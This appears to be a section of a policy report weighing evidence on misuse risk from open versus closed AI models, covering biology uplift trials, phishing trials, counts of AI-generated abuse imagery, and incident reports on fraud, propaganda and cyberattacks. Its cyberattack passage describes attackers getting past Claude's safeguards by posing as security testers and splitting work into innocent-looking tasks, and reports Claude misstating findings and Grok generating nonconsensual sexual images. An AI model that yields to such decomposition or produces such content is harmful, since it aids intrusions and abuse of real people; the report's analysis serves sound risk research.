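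Brent and McKelvey held conversations about recovering a virus from synthetic DNA with three 2024 models: the open model Llama 3.1 405B and the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers reported that all three gave accurate guidance.

The conversations tested the models' knowledge without a comparison group or a beginner trying to follow the instructions. They therefore resemble the demonstrations of 2023 more than RAND's own experiment, and they do not overturn that experiment's result. They also give little reason to blame open release in particular, because the two closed models provided the guidance too.

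In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Sara Hooker and co-authors judged that research on the subject was immature and often speculative, and that the available literature did not point to an immediate risk from current language models. Brent and McKelvey also criticised the existing tests, but they concluded that poor testing had hidden a danger.

AI companies grew more concerned in the same period. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk class for biology. Before releasing Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, Anthropic ran uplift trials in which beginners worked on acquiring biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude gave these participants notable uplift, and that this finding contributed to the stricter safeguards Anthropic applied to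 Claude Opus 4. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, only a very large effect can be distinguished from chance, and the result depends heavily on who happened to be in each group.

### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI or SecureBio, gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models, all closed, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

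Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without the models to just over 17 per cent with them. That is about three and a half times as high, not 4.16 times as the abstract states. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with the models divided by the odds without them. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

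On a test of practical virology, beginners scored an average of 5.1 per cent without a model and 27.7 per cent with one, above the 22.2 per cent that experts achieved with the internet alone. Beginners with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The one exception to the models' benefit among the eight sets of tasks was a long virology exercise, on which beginners did about equally well with and without them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models had less to add there because everyone received the most important scientific paper at the start.

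The comparison is limited partly because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners often had longer. Ten people from outside science and engineering answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between working with and without models. This removes many differences between individuals from the comparison, but ten people are still a narrow sample of beginners.

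The models often did better alone than people did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent, while beginners with models scored 25.3 per cent. A beginner who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may reject good advice or choose the worse of two answers.

Of the participants with models, 89.6 per cent gave no indication of trouble with safeguards. This suggests that the closed models of mid-2025 rarely stopped a beginner from getting help with such questions. The figure is weaker evidence that attackers would get help, because safeguards may respond differently to an openly malicious request than to an exam question.

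### Beginners in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

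The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that represent parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with a language model did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without one (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

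Results on the individual tasks were more mixed. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. People with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

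To make better use of sparse data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main outcome, but it shows more clearly which effects remain plausible. A modest benefit is likely, and a tenfold increase on a typical task would be very hard to reconcile with the data.

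Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4 per cent with them, which would have given their trial a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent) and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore good evidence against the large effect the researchers expected, but not against a smaller one.

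The laboratory trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues used models from roughly the same period but found very different amounts of uplift. Much of the difference comes from their tasks. A written question requires only a correct answer, while a beginner in a laboratory also has to pick the right materials, handle cells without contaminating them and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task, and beginners could not easily spot these mistakes.

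The participants may have got less from the models than they could have, since two in five people with access never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But those who used the models most did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial did not include later models, specialised biology software or automated equipment. But it supplied a working laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, which would make the work easier than for an attacker starting with nothing.

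### Phishing trials that counted clicks

Phishing is easier to test realistically because researchers can send people deceptive messages and count how many click a link. This measures the share of readers an email deceives, which is one of the figures missing from Hazell's demonstration with messages to members of Parliament.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes a trial of four kinds of phishing email. In the control group, which received generic phishing emails from online databases, 19 to 28 per cent of recipients clicked. Emails written by GPT-4 did better, at 30 to 44 per cent, but not as well as emails that people designed using a set of rules called the V-Triad, at 69 to 79 per cent. Emails made with both GPT-4 and the V-Triad drew clicks from 43 to 81 per cent of recipients.

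A year later the gap had closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which researchers emailed 101 people they had recruited.

| Source of the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic scam emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with some human help | 56% |

The AI emails' advantage over generic scam emails is too large to put down to chance, but their tie with the human experts' emails is less certain. If each of the four groups had about 25 people, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the AI and expert emails would extend roughly 28 percentage points in either direction, so the AI emails could have been much better or much worse than the experts'.

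AI-generated emails made people far more likely to click than generic emails did, but apparently no more likely than expert emails did. AI's benefit to a fraudster over expert writing would therefore be the labour it saves. Hazell's argument about cheap, tailored messages depends on their succeeding about as often as messages written by people, and the 2024 trial gives that assumption some support.

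*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) describes a smaller test, of text messages, with less skilled human writers. Twenty-five people ranked messages tailored to them, some written by GPT-4 and others by students with no special expertise, and marked the point above which they thought they would click. They placed 28.0 per cent of GPT-4's messages and 21.3 per cent of the students' messages above it. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance. The test also measured what people expected to do, and someone studying a message for an experiment may be more suspicious than someone glancing at a phone.

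The subject of a text message seemed to matter more than its author. Participants put 38 per cent of messages about jobs above their threshold, compared with 19 per cent of those about hobbies and 17 per cent about social media.

These trials provide stronger evidence than a sample email that only its author has judged, but several more steps must follow a click before anyone loses money. The recipient may become suspicious on the next page, or a bank may stop the payment. None of the trials compared an open model with a closed one.

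Studies of influence operations need a different measure, such as whether people change their opinions after reading a message. Hong and colleagues list political persuasion among the subjects in which randomised trials have often produced results that tests of the models alone did not suggest. Such trials could compare text from an open model with text from a closed model or a human writer. They would not measure how many readers a covert network could reach, which was the main gap in Musser's estimate of the cost of propaganda.

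### From uplift to the effect of open release

The experiments used several baselines, but none was a closed model tested against an open one.

| Study | What it tested | Baseline | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Planning an attack | Internet alone | Two unnamed chatbots with safeguards |
| OpenAI | Finding information | Internet alone | GPT-4; no refusals in the experts' version |
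| Zhang and colleagues | Knowledge and computer-based work | Internet alone | Several, including leading closed models |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | Internet alone | Closed models without separate filters |
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | Clicks on emails | Generic phishing emails; human-designed emails | GPT-4 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* | Clicks on emails | Generic scam emails; human experts | Language models, with and without human help |
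| *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* | Intended clicks on texts | Student authors | GPT-4 |

For the biological studies, the formula from the start of the report can be used to estimate roughly how much risk open release adds. An uplift trial of a model without safeguards estimates *R(open) − R(search)*. Multiplying that by *s*, the share of users whom a closed model's safeguards stop, gives the marginal risk compared with an equally capable closed model. Because *s* is at most 1, this marginal risk cannot be larger than the uplift.

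Zhang and colleagues found accuracy of 5 per cent with web search and 17 per cent with the closed models, and one participant in ten did not clearly get past the safeguards. If the safeguards stopped that one participant in ten, *s* is 0.1, and an equally capable open model would give accuracy of about 18 per cent. Open release would then add a little over one percentage point compared with the closed models and 13 points compared with web search. If safeguards stopped nine users in ten, accuracy with the closed models would fall to about 6 per cent, and open release would add about 12 points compared with them. These figures measure accuracy on a biology test, not rates of successful attacks.

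The calculation also assumes that the open model is as good as the closed ones. That was doubtful in mid-2025, but open models have since had more than a year to catch up, longer than the lag Epoch AI estimated. A trial could measure the effect of safeguards and the difference in capability directly by comparing three groups: one using web search, one using a closed model with its safeguards, and one using an open model without any.

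## Counts of sexual abuse imagery made with open image models

To study child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), researchers look for images that people have already made, count them, and try to work out which tools produced them. They cannot ask volunteers to make such images to see whether an open model helps. Observation is weaker evidence of causation than a randomised trial, but it records harm to actual people, which no trial of phishing emails or biology questions has done.

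### Why investigators can count these images

A sexual image of a real person harms that person once someone makes and shares it, so an investigator who finds such an image has found harm that has already occurred. Phishing emails and instructions for growing a virus do harm only if someone acts on them, so an investigator who finds those still has to estimate how many readers believed the email or how many attackers had a laboratory.

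Organisations that look for CSAM also had years of experience with photographic material before generated images began to appear. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), in *Harm without limits* (2026), describes itself as one of the few hotlines in the world with authority to search for the material as well as respond to public reports. In the United States, online platforms must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). US platforms have no equivalent duty to report intimate images of adults, which is one reason the figures for NCII are less direct.

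There are often clues to how these images were made. A file's metadata sometimes names the model and software that produced it, and people who share the images on forums discuss their tools. Anyone can remove the metadata, but fraudulent emails rarely contain any comparable clues.

### The forum study of 2023

The study Kapoor and colleagues graded most highly was a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation. In *Generative ML and CSAM*, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) found that under 1 per cent of the forum material was photorealistic and computer-generated, and linked most generated images to Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists had been improving open image generators to make realistic adult pornography, and the same models and techniques worked for images of children. Thiel and colleagues expected images indistinguishable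 from photographs to become common very soon.

*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes some of the history before Stable Diffusion, a period the forum study did not measure. In 2003, the US Congress banned computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer could not tell from pictures of a real child. Over the next twenty years, no court ruled on whether that wording was constitutional, perhaps because generated images were not realistic enough for it to apply. Child-safety researchers began detecting highly realistic generated images in early 2023.

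The timing suggests that the baseline was close to zero. Timing alone does not show that open models were responsible, because closed image generators such as Midjourney became public in the same year as Stable Diffusion. The case against open release therefore depends on evidence linking the imagery to Stable Diffusion.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In a case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of making CSAM in dark-web communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. That version dates from 2022, and its training data included some CSAM, as well as sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. Later official versions had more controls, but Pfefferkorn notes that people kept using the early ones.

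*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion a "significant step-change" from earlier tools like face-swapping software, because people without technical expertise could use the new models too. Portnoff also co-wrote the forum study, and Thorn co-published it, so the three sources are not independent.

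### How a share below 1 per cent earned the top grade

The review by Kapoor and colleagues graded how well a study supported its case, and a small effect can be well supported. Suppose a forum holds 100,000 images, 800 of them are photorealistic and computer-generated, and investigators trace 600 of those 800 to Stable Diffusion. If nobody could make such images before, the open model accounts for at most 600 additional images. The true figure could be lower, because some of the makers might have found another tool. By contrast, an email provider that blocks a billion phishing messages may not know whether open models were used to write half of them or none. The evidence that open models contribute to phishing is therefore far weaker, even though phishing is a far larger problem.

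The share is also a poor measure of the four added harms that Thiel and colleagues named, because none of them grows in proportion to the number of images.

Renewed victimisation depends on how many children's likenesses offenders use. One fine-tuned model can produce any number of new images of the same child. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum. Some reproduced the likeness of known victims. In another case, offenders had trained models on abuse images of a girl who is now in her twenties, and anyone could download the models for free.

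A person can falsely claim that a real photograph is synthetic without ever having used an image generator, as long as the court knows that convincing fakes exist. This harm is still mostly potential. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, such arguments have so far been limited in CSAM cases, although courts already face disputes about other synthetic media.

Moderators' workload rises with the number of images they have to question. If 100 images in a set of 10,000 are synthetic and look exactly like photographs, a moderator has to question whether each of the 10,000 shows a real child who needs help. IWF analysts say they can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the event never happened.

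Police face the same problem of separating real images from generated ones. Pfefferkorn had predicted that platforms in the United States would probably report both and leave the authorities to sort them. Police also face gaps in the law. In February 2025, Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed wholly AI-generated CSAM. The operation identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

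### Links and visits to "undressing" services

For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the study in the review was Lakatos's *A Revealing Picture* (2023). Kapoor and colleagues write that it examined online comments directing people to undressing services, before and after open image generators became widely available, and reported tens of millions of unique visitors to the sites.

These figures measure activity around the images and not the images themselves. Comments with links show how hard the services were advertising, and one operator can post thousands. Visits show interest. To get from visits to images takes two more numbers:

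*images = visitors × share who make any × images per maker*

Twenty million visitors would make 200,000 images if one in a hundred made a single image, and 10 million if one in ten made five each. Lakatos's counts are compatible with either total, although both would mean a great many victims.

Lakatos made no comparison with closed models or Photoshop, so the grade for marginal risk stayed at partial. Lakatos also did not describe the risk from older face-swapping tools. These omissions matter because people wanted such images before 2022, as the Telegram bot had shown, and some of the new services' customers may have moved from older ones. Lakatos's data are not enough to determine what fraction did, but if a quarter of 20 million visitors would otherwise have used an older tool, the services attracted 15 million new users, and the other 5 million belong in the baseline.

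A comparison with closed models would also have needed some care, because customers of an undressing service never handle a model's weights. They upload a photograph to a website whose operator runs an open model. Open release can therefore reach people who could not install a model themselves, so a test of how difficult Stable Diffusion is to run would underestimate the effect of open release. However, commercial services are vulnerable because they need to collect money, and Lakatos discusses payment companies such as PayPal withdrawing from such sites.

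More recent evidence on the number of victims comes partly from asking young people. A study in 11 countries by UNICEF, the children's charity network ECPAT and Interpol, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, found that at least 1.2 million children had disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Such questions can reveal images that stay on a classmate's phone and never reach a hotline, but victims seldom know what software made them. In South Korea, where thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated on Telegram in 2024, more than 80 per cent of the people police arrested were teenagers.

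### The counts for 2025 and 2026

The IWF and NCMEC have published much larger numbers since the reports of 2023 and 2024. The two organisations count different things, and each series has a break, so a simple reading of its trend is misleading.

| Organisation and period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IWF, 2023 | More than 20,000 | Suspected AI-generated images |
| IWF, 2024 | 13 | AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse |
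| IWF, 2025 | 8,029 | Images and videos assessed as showing realistic child sexual abuse; 3,443 were videos |
| IWF, January–June 2026 | 6,310 | Still images that met the legal definition of CSAM |
| NCMEC, 2023 | 4,700 | Reports with a link to generative AI |
| NCMEC, 2024 | 67,000 | Reports with a link to generative AI |
| NCMEC, 2025 | 1.5 million | The same, including 1.1 million from Amazon |

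The IWF's figures appear to fall between 2023 and 2025 because they use different definitions. The 2023 figure, relayed by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, covers images that analysts suspected were AI-generated, while the 2025 figure includes only items that analysts assessed and found to show realistic abuse.

The number of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443, an increase of more than 26,000 per cent. The percentage is so large mainly because the technology barely worked in 2024, when the IWF's analysts were seeing their first fully synthetic videos, with jerky movement and flickering pictures. The absolute number and the severity of the videos are more informative. The IWF placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most serious category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of the other criminal videos it saw in 2025.

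The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) compares the number of still images in the first six months of 2026 with the number in all of 2025, which understates how quickly the count grew. Subtracting the videos from the 2025 total leaves 4,586 images, or about 380 a month. In early 2026 there were about 1,050 a month, nearly three times as many.

These figures could be too low or too high. IWF analysts record an item as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they count convincing fakes as photographs when those clues are missing. This undercount probably grows as the images improve. Analysts also cannot see what people keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted networks. But some of the reported growth may come from the hotline spending more time searching. AI-generated material is still a small share of what the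 IWF handles.

#### What NCMEC's 1.5 million reports contain

NCMEC's total for 2025 is more than twenty times that for 2024, but most of the increase has little to do with people generating images. NCMEC attributes 1.1 million of the reports to Amazon's AI services. These reports concerned material in data Amazon had collected to train AI, and its presence there does not show that a model made it. NCMEC says the reports contained no information anyone could act on. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) and said Amazon had given almost no information about where the data came from.

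The confusion arose because the CyberTipline's reporting form gave companies a single "Generative AI" box to tick, whatever the connection to AI was. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon ticked the box 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, and for six months outsiders could not tell what those ticks meant.

Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain, roughly six times the total for 2024. NCMEC divides them into five categories. More than 7,000 reports were about users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, more than 30,000 were about users who tried to generate it, and more than 12,000 others were again about training data. The first of these categories is the closest to what Thiel and colleagues counted. It makes up about 2 per cent of the 400,000 reports and less than 0.1 per cent of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in NCMEC's *The Work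 Never Stops* (2026).

Childlight, a child-safety research institute, used the figure of 400,000 in November 2026 to report a rise of more than 8,400 per cent since 2023. Its researchers added that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed to the rise, according to International Business Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Their caution should be taken seriously because the box is ambiguous.

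The next figures may be distorted in the opposite direction. A temporary exemption that had let online platforms search voluntarily for CSAM in the European Union expired on 3 April 2026. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records that reports about EU countries fell by about 58 per cent during an earlier gap in legal cover for these searches. A similar fall in 2026 would not mean that people were making or sharing less of the material.

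#### What the later counts say about open models

None of the later totals separates open from closed models. In the strongest recent statement, the Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate CSAM, because they run offline and nobody moderates their use. This is a judgement by analysts who read offenders' discussions and see the files they exchange, and it agrees with Thorn's case study. But it depends heavily on dark-web forums, whose users care more than most about staying anonymous.

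Some cases involve other software. Hugh Nelson, whom a British court convicted in 2024 of making abuse images from ordinary photographs of real children, used a 3D graphics program with an AI function. The later figures are therefore good evidence that AI-generated abuse imagery has increased, but weaker evidence of how much of the increase came from open release. On that second question, the small forum study of 2023 remains more informative than totals many times larger, because it connected the images it counted to a family of models.

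### When a closed service made the images

In the HAI brief, Bommasani and colleagues gave two reasons to think that closed image generators posed less risk of NCII and CSAM: their safeguards were relatively more effective in this area, and monitoring could deter people from trying, especially with images of real people. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a test case for both reasons. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, runs on remote servers, so xAI controls what it will produce.

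In December 2025, Copyleaks, which detects plagiarism and AI-generated content, estimated that Grok was making about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that users had been able to make sexually explicit images of women and minors. The following month, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and xAI announced measures to stop users from creating pictures of people in minimal clothing.

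Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced differ greatly. Copyleaks's estimate of one nonconsensual image a minute comes to 1,440 a day, which would match the Telegram bot's 100,000 images in about ten weeks. The IWF cites a January 2026 *Guardian* article whose headline gives another study's figure of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because the higher one covers sexualised images in general, while Copyleaks counted only nonconsensual ones.

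The episode weakens the brief's first reason. A closed developer can block these requests, but keeping the weights private does not oblige it to. The share of users whom a closed model's safeguards stop, *s* in the earlier notation, varies by service and over time. Bommasani and colleagues were writing in 2023 about closed models as a group, and "relatively more effective" may have been a fair description then, but it does not hold for every closed service in 2026.

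A closed service with weak safeguards can be more harmful than an open model because it is easier to use. Suppose 1,000 people each want to make a sexual image of someone they know, and 100 of them can do so with an open model. If 700 are willing to use a popular hosted service and it refuses 95 per cent of them, 35 succeed, so the open model adds 65 successes by comparison. If the service refuses nobody, all 700 succeed, and the open model's marginal risk is minus 600. The open model's advantage over the unguarded service shrinks if someone builds a simple undressing website on it, which is why Lakatos's findings are relevant here.

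The evidence gave more support to the brief's second reason, deterrence, in the case of CSAM. IWF analysts saw offenders on dark-web forums advise one another against cloud services such as Grok Imagine because the company might keep records that led to them. Some forums banned members who tried to use such services. However, in January 2026 the analysts found one offender who shared 16 images and said they came from Grok. Three met the legal threshold for CSAM, in the least severe of the UK's three categories, and the IWF could not verify how the person had made them.

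People who used Grok to undress adults evidently worried less about being identified. They may have thought the images were legal or that nobody would pursue them. The HAI brief assessed NCII and CSAM together, and this difference is a good reason to assess them separately. Fear of being traced can deter a committed child abuser from using a closed service even when its filters are poor, but it does little to protect a woman whose acquaintance sees nothing wrong with making the picture.

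Open and closed models are also sometimes used together. According to the IWF, some forum users hid their purpose and asked closed chatbots for technical help with open image tools. A closed model that refuses to make abuse imagery can therefore still help someone make it elsewhere, and a count of the closed model's own images would not include that help.

Despite Grok's failure, closed services still have the advantage that the company can change the system for all its users. xAI announced new restrictions after public pressure and a state investigation gave it reason to act, though the announcement does not prove that they worked. Nobody could restrict Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way, and offenders were still using it two years after its release.

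## Incident reports on voice-cloning scams, influence operations and cyberattacks

Real-world evidence about voice-cloning scams, influence operations and cyberattacks consists mostly of individual cases that victims, police, security companies and AI developers happen to notice and report. This is because cloned-voice calls usually leave no audio file to examine, and investigators can seldom tell from a propagandist's posts or an intruder's commands which model helped write them. The cases show that people use AI for all three purposes, but they give little idea of how often, or of how much open release contributes.

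### The voice-cloning cases behind the 2023 reports

The 2023 reports relied on very few cases. Seger and colleagues cited the $35 million theft from a Japanese firm, which happened before the release of the open models they were worried about. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that criminals had obtained money in a number of scams over the previous few months by imitating victims' friends or family, and linked to a Houston television station's story about an arrest. Neither report connected its cases to an open model.

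Bommasani and colleagues doubted that cloned voices had made fraud worse, because Americans were already reporting tens of thousands of traditional scams a year to the Federal Trade Commission. This is a fair point, since a caller who pretends to be a grandson in trouble can succeed without any software. But a large baseline makes an increase harder to see, and doesn't show that the increase is small. If there are 50,000 ordinary impersonation scams a year and voice cloning adds 500, the total rises by 1 per cent. That rise could easily be lost in normal variation, even though 500 more people have lost money. Settling the question would require comparing how often calls succeed with and without a cloned voice.

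The 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone, which Kapoor and colleagues graded for this harm, does not make that comparison either. Ovadya and Whittlestone cited a July 2019 BBC story about criminals using fake voices to steal money, which gave them some evidence that the misuse had begun. Their main contribution was to explain what would make it spread. For example, telephone fraudsters already have staff and routines, and could add a cloned voice without changing their strategy. They also warned against being reassured by a lack of known cases, because a technology that nobody has misused yet may be years or only days from becoming a usable product.

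Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 paper described how Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made it harder to copy someone's voice without consent by requiring users to speak particular phrases instead of uploading a recording. A company can enforce such a rule only while it controls the software, which is a reason to expect closed voice services to stop some fraudsters whom open software would not. But as Kapoor and colleagues noted, the paper contains little analysis of how well such measures work. It also gives no figure for the share of voice-cloning scams that involved open software.

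### What the FBI's fraud figures count

The FBI now reports some AI-related fraud separately. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and $893 million in losses. Investment fraud accounts for about 70 per cent of those losses.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share of losses |
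|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |

The figure closest to voice cloning is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, less than 1 per cent of the AI-related total. The FBI counts them under confidence and romance fraud, a category in which total reported losses rose by $257 million between 2024 and 2025. AI-related fraud made up $19 million of the category's losses, so even if none of it would have happened without AI, it would explain only about 7 per cent of the rise.

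These numbers are weak evidence because the FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that refers to AI, so they could be too low or too high. A victim who does not know that a voice was cloned will not mention AI, while someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme probably will, even if the fraudsters used no AI. Losses to all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, which the FBI takes to show that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The gap between this total and the losses labelled "AI Related" could equally mean that most of the fraud did not involve AI.

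The FBI does not record which software criminals use, so its figures cannot show whether open voice models increase fraud. The HAI brief concluded in late 2023 that the effect of voice cloning was unclear, and that conclusion still fits the evidence.

### Influence operations with little audience

The fullest accounts of influence operations come from the companies whose models the propagandists used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations, all of which used Claude, a closed model. LKM Company, a French advertising agency that appears to have sold political content to clients, ran one of them through about 70 invented news websites, a matching set of accounts on X, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic found drew little visible response.

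Anthropic rated each operation's reach on a six-step scale, where category one means the material stayed within one community on one platform. LKM's network reached category two. An operation in the Central African Republic reached category four with the help of a local radio station. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts and posts, which the station broadcast every day. Across the nine cases, state media outlets had the widest genuine audiences.

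This supports Bommasani and colleagues' view that distribution limits propaganda more than writing does. Claude could write thousands of articles for websites nobody visited, while the radio station already had listeners. However, Anthropic closed several operations before they had time to grow, which may partly explain why it found small audiences. It also cannot follow an operation after the text leaves Claude, so it relies on outside researchers and public reporting to learn what happens next.

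OpenAI's reports describe similar cases on ChatGPT, which is also closed. People who very probably worked from Russia used it to write comments, mostly in English, for five platforms. OpenAI judged that the campaign reached relatively small audiences. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators who posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts across several platforms. Musser's cost estimate left out this kind of help with distribution.

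The safeguards on Claude, a closed model, somewhat hindered the operator in the Central African Republic. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, apparently so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. An open model without safeguards would probably have complied. However, Claude continued to produce propaganda for the same operator until Anthropic removed the account.

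### Break-ins that used closed models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) reported that criminals had used Claude in a large extortion operation and that someone with only basic coding skills had sold ransomware made with it. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a more automated attack, in which a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

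Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the technical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. To get around Claude's safeguards, the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The attackers had to check the results carefully, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

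The group relied mainly on open-source security software, such as network scanners, but the model that directed these programs was closed.

Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involve a wider range of attackers, and again all of them used Claude. A French-speaking activist tracked 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least a third of them. A Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents watch for security products detecting its malware, then rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic concludes that the attacks were familiar but that the labour they require had become much cheaper.

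Several of these attackers did some or all of their work with stolen access keys. For a month, the activist used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Stolen keys weaken the deterrent that Bommasani and colleagues saw in closed services, because investigators who trace a key find another victim instead of the attacker.

### Why closed models dominate the record

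Almost every case so far involved a closed model, partly because companies that run closed models reported the cases. Anthropic can read what people ask Claude to do, and OpenAI can do the same for ChatGPT. When someone runs an open model on a private computer, nobody keeps a log that an outside investigator could search.

Suppose that attackers run 100 operations with closed models and 400 with open ones. If developers detect 30 per cent of the operations on their own services, and security researchers manage to identify the model in 2 per cent of the others, the public record will contain 30 closed cases and 8 open ones. Someone who counted the cases would conclude that attackers used closed models 79 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. In general,

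*recorded closed cases / recorded open cases = (closed operations / open operations) × (closed detection rate / open detection rate)*.

Nobody knows what share of misuse is detected for either open or closed models, so nobody can estimate from recorded incidents how often each is actually misused. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only what people do with Claude. According to an Anthropic analysis, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but there is no equivalent number for Llama or DeepSeek. The published cases are also not a representative sample of misuse on Claude, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

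Attackers who use several models make the record still harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and asked about automating more of the work with DeepSeek, an open model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that attackers in OpenAI's cases typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their schemes with other models. If the other model is open, the planning may be the only part that any developer sees.

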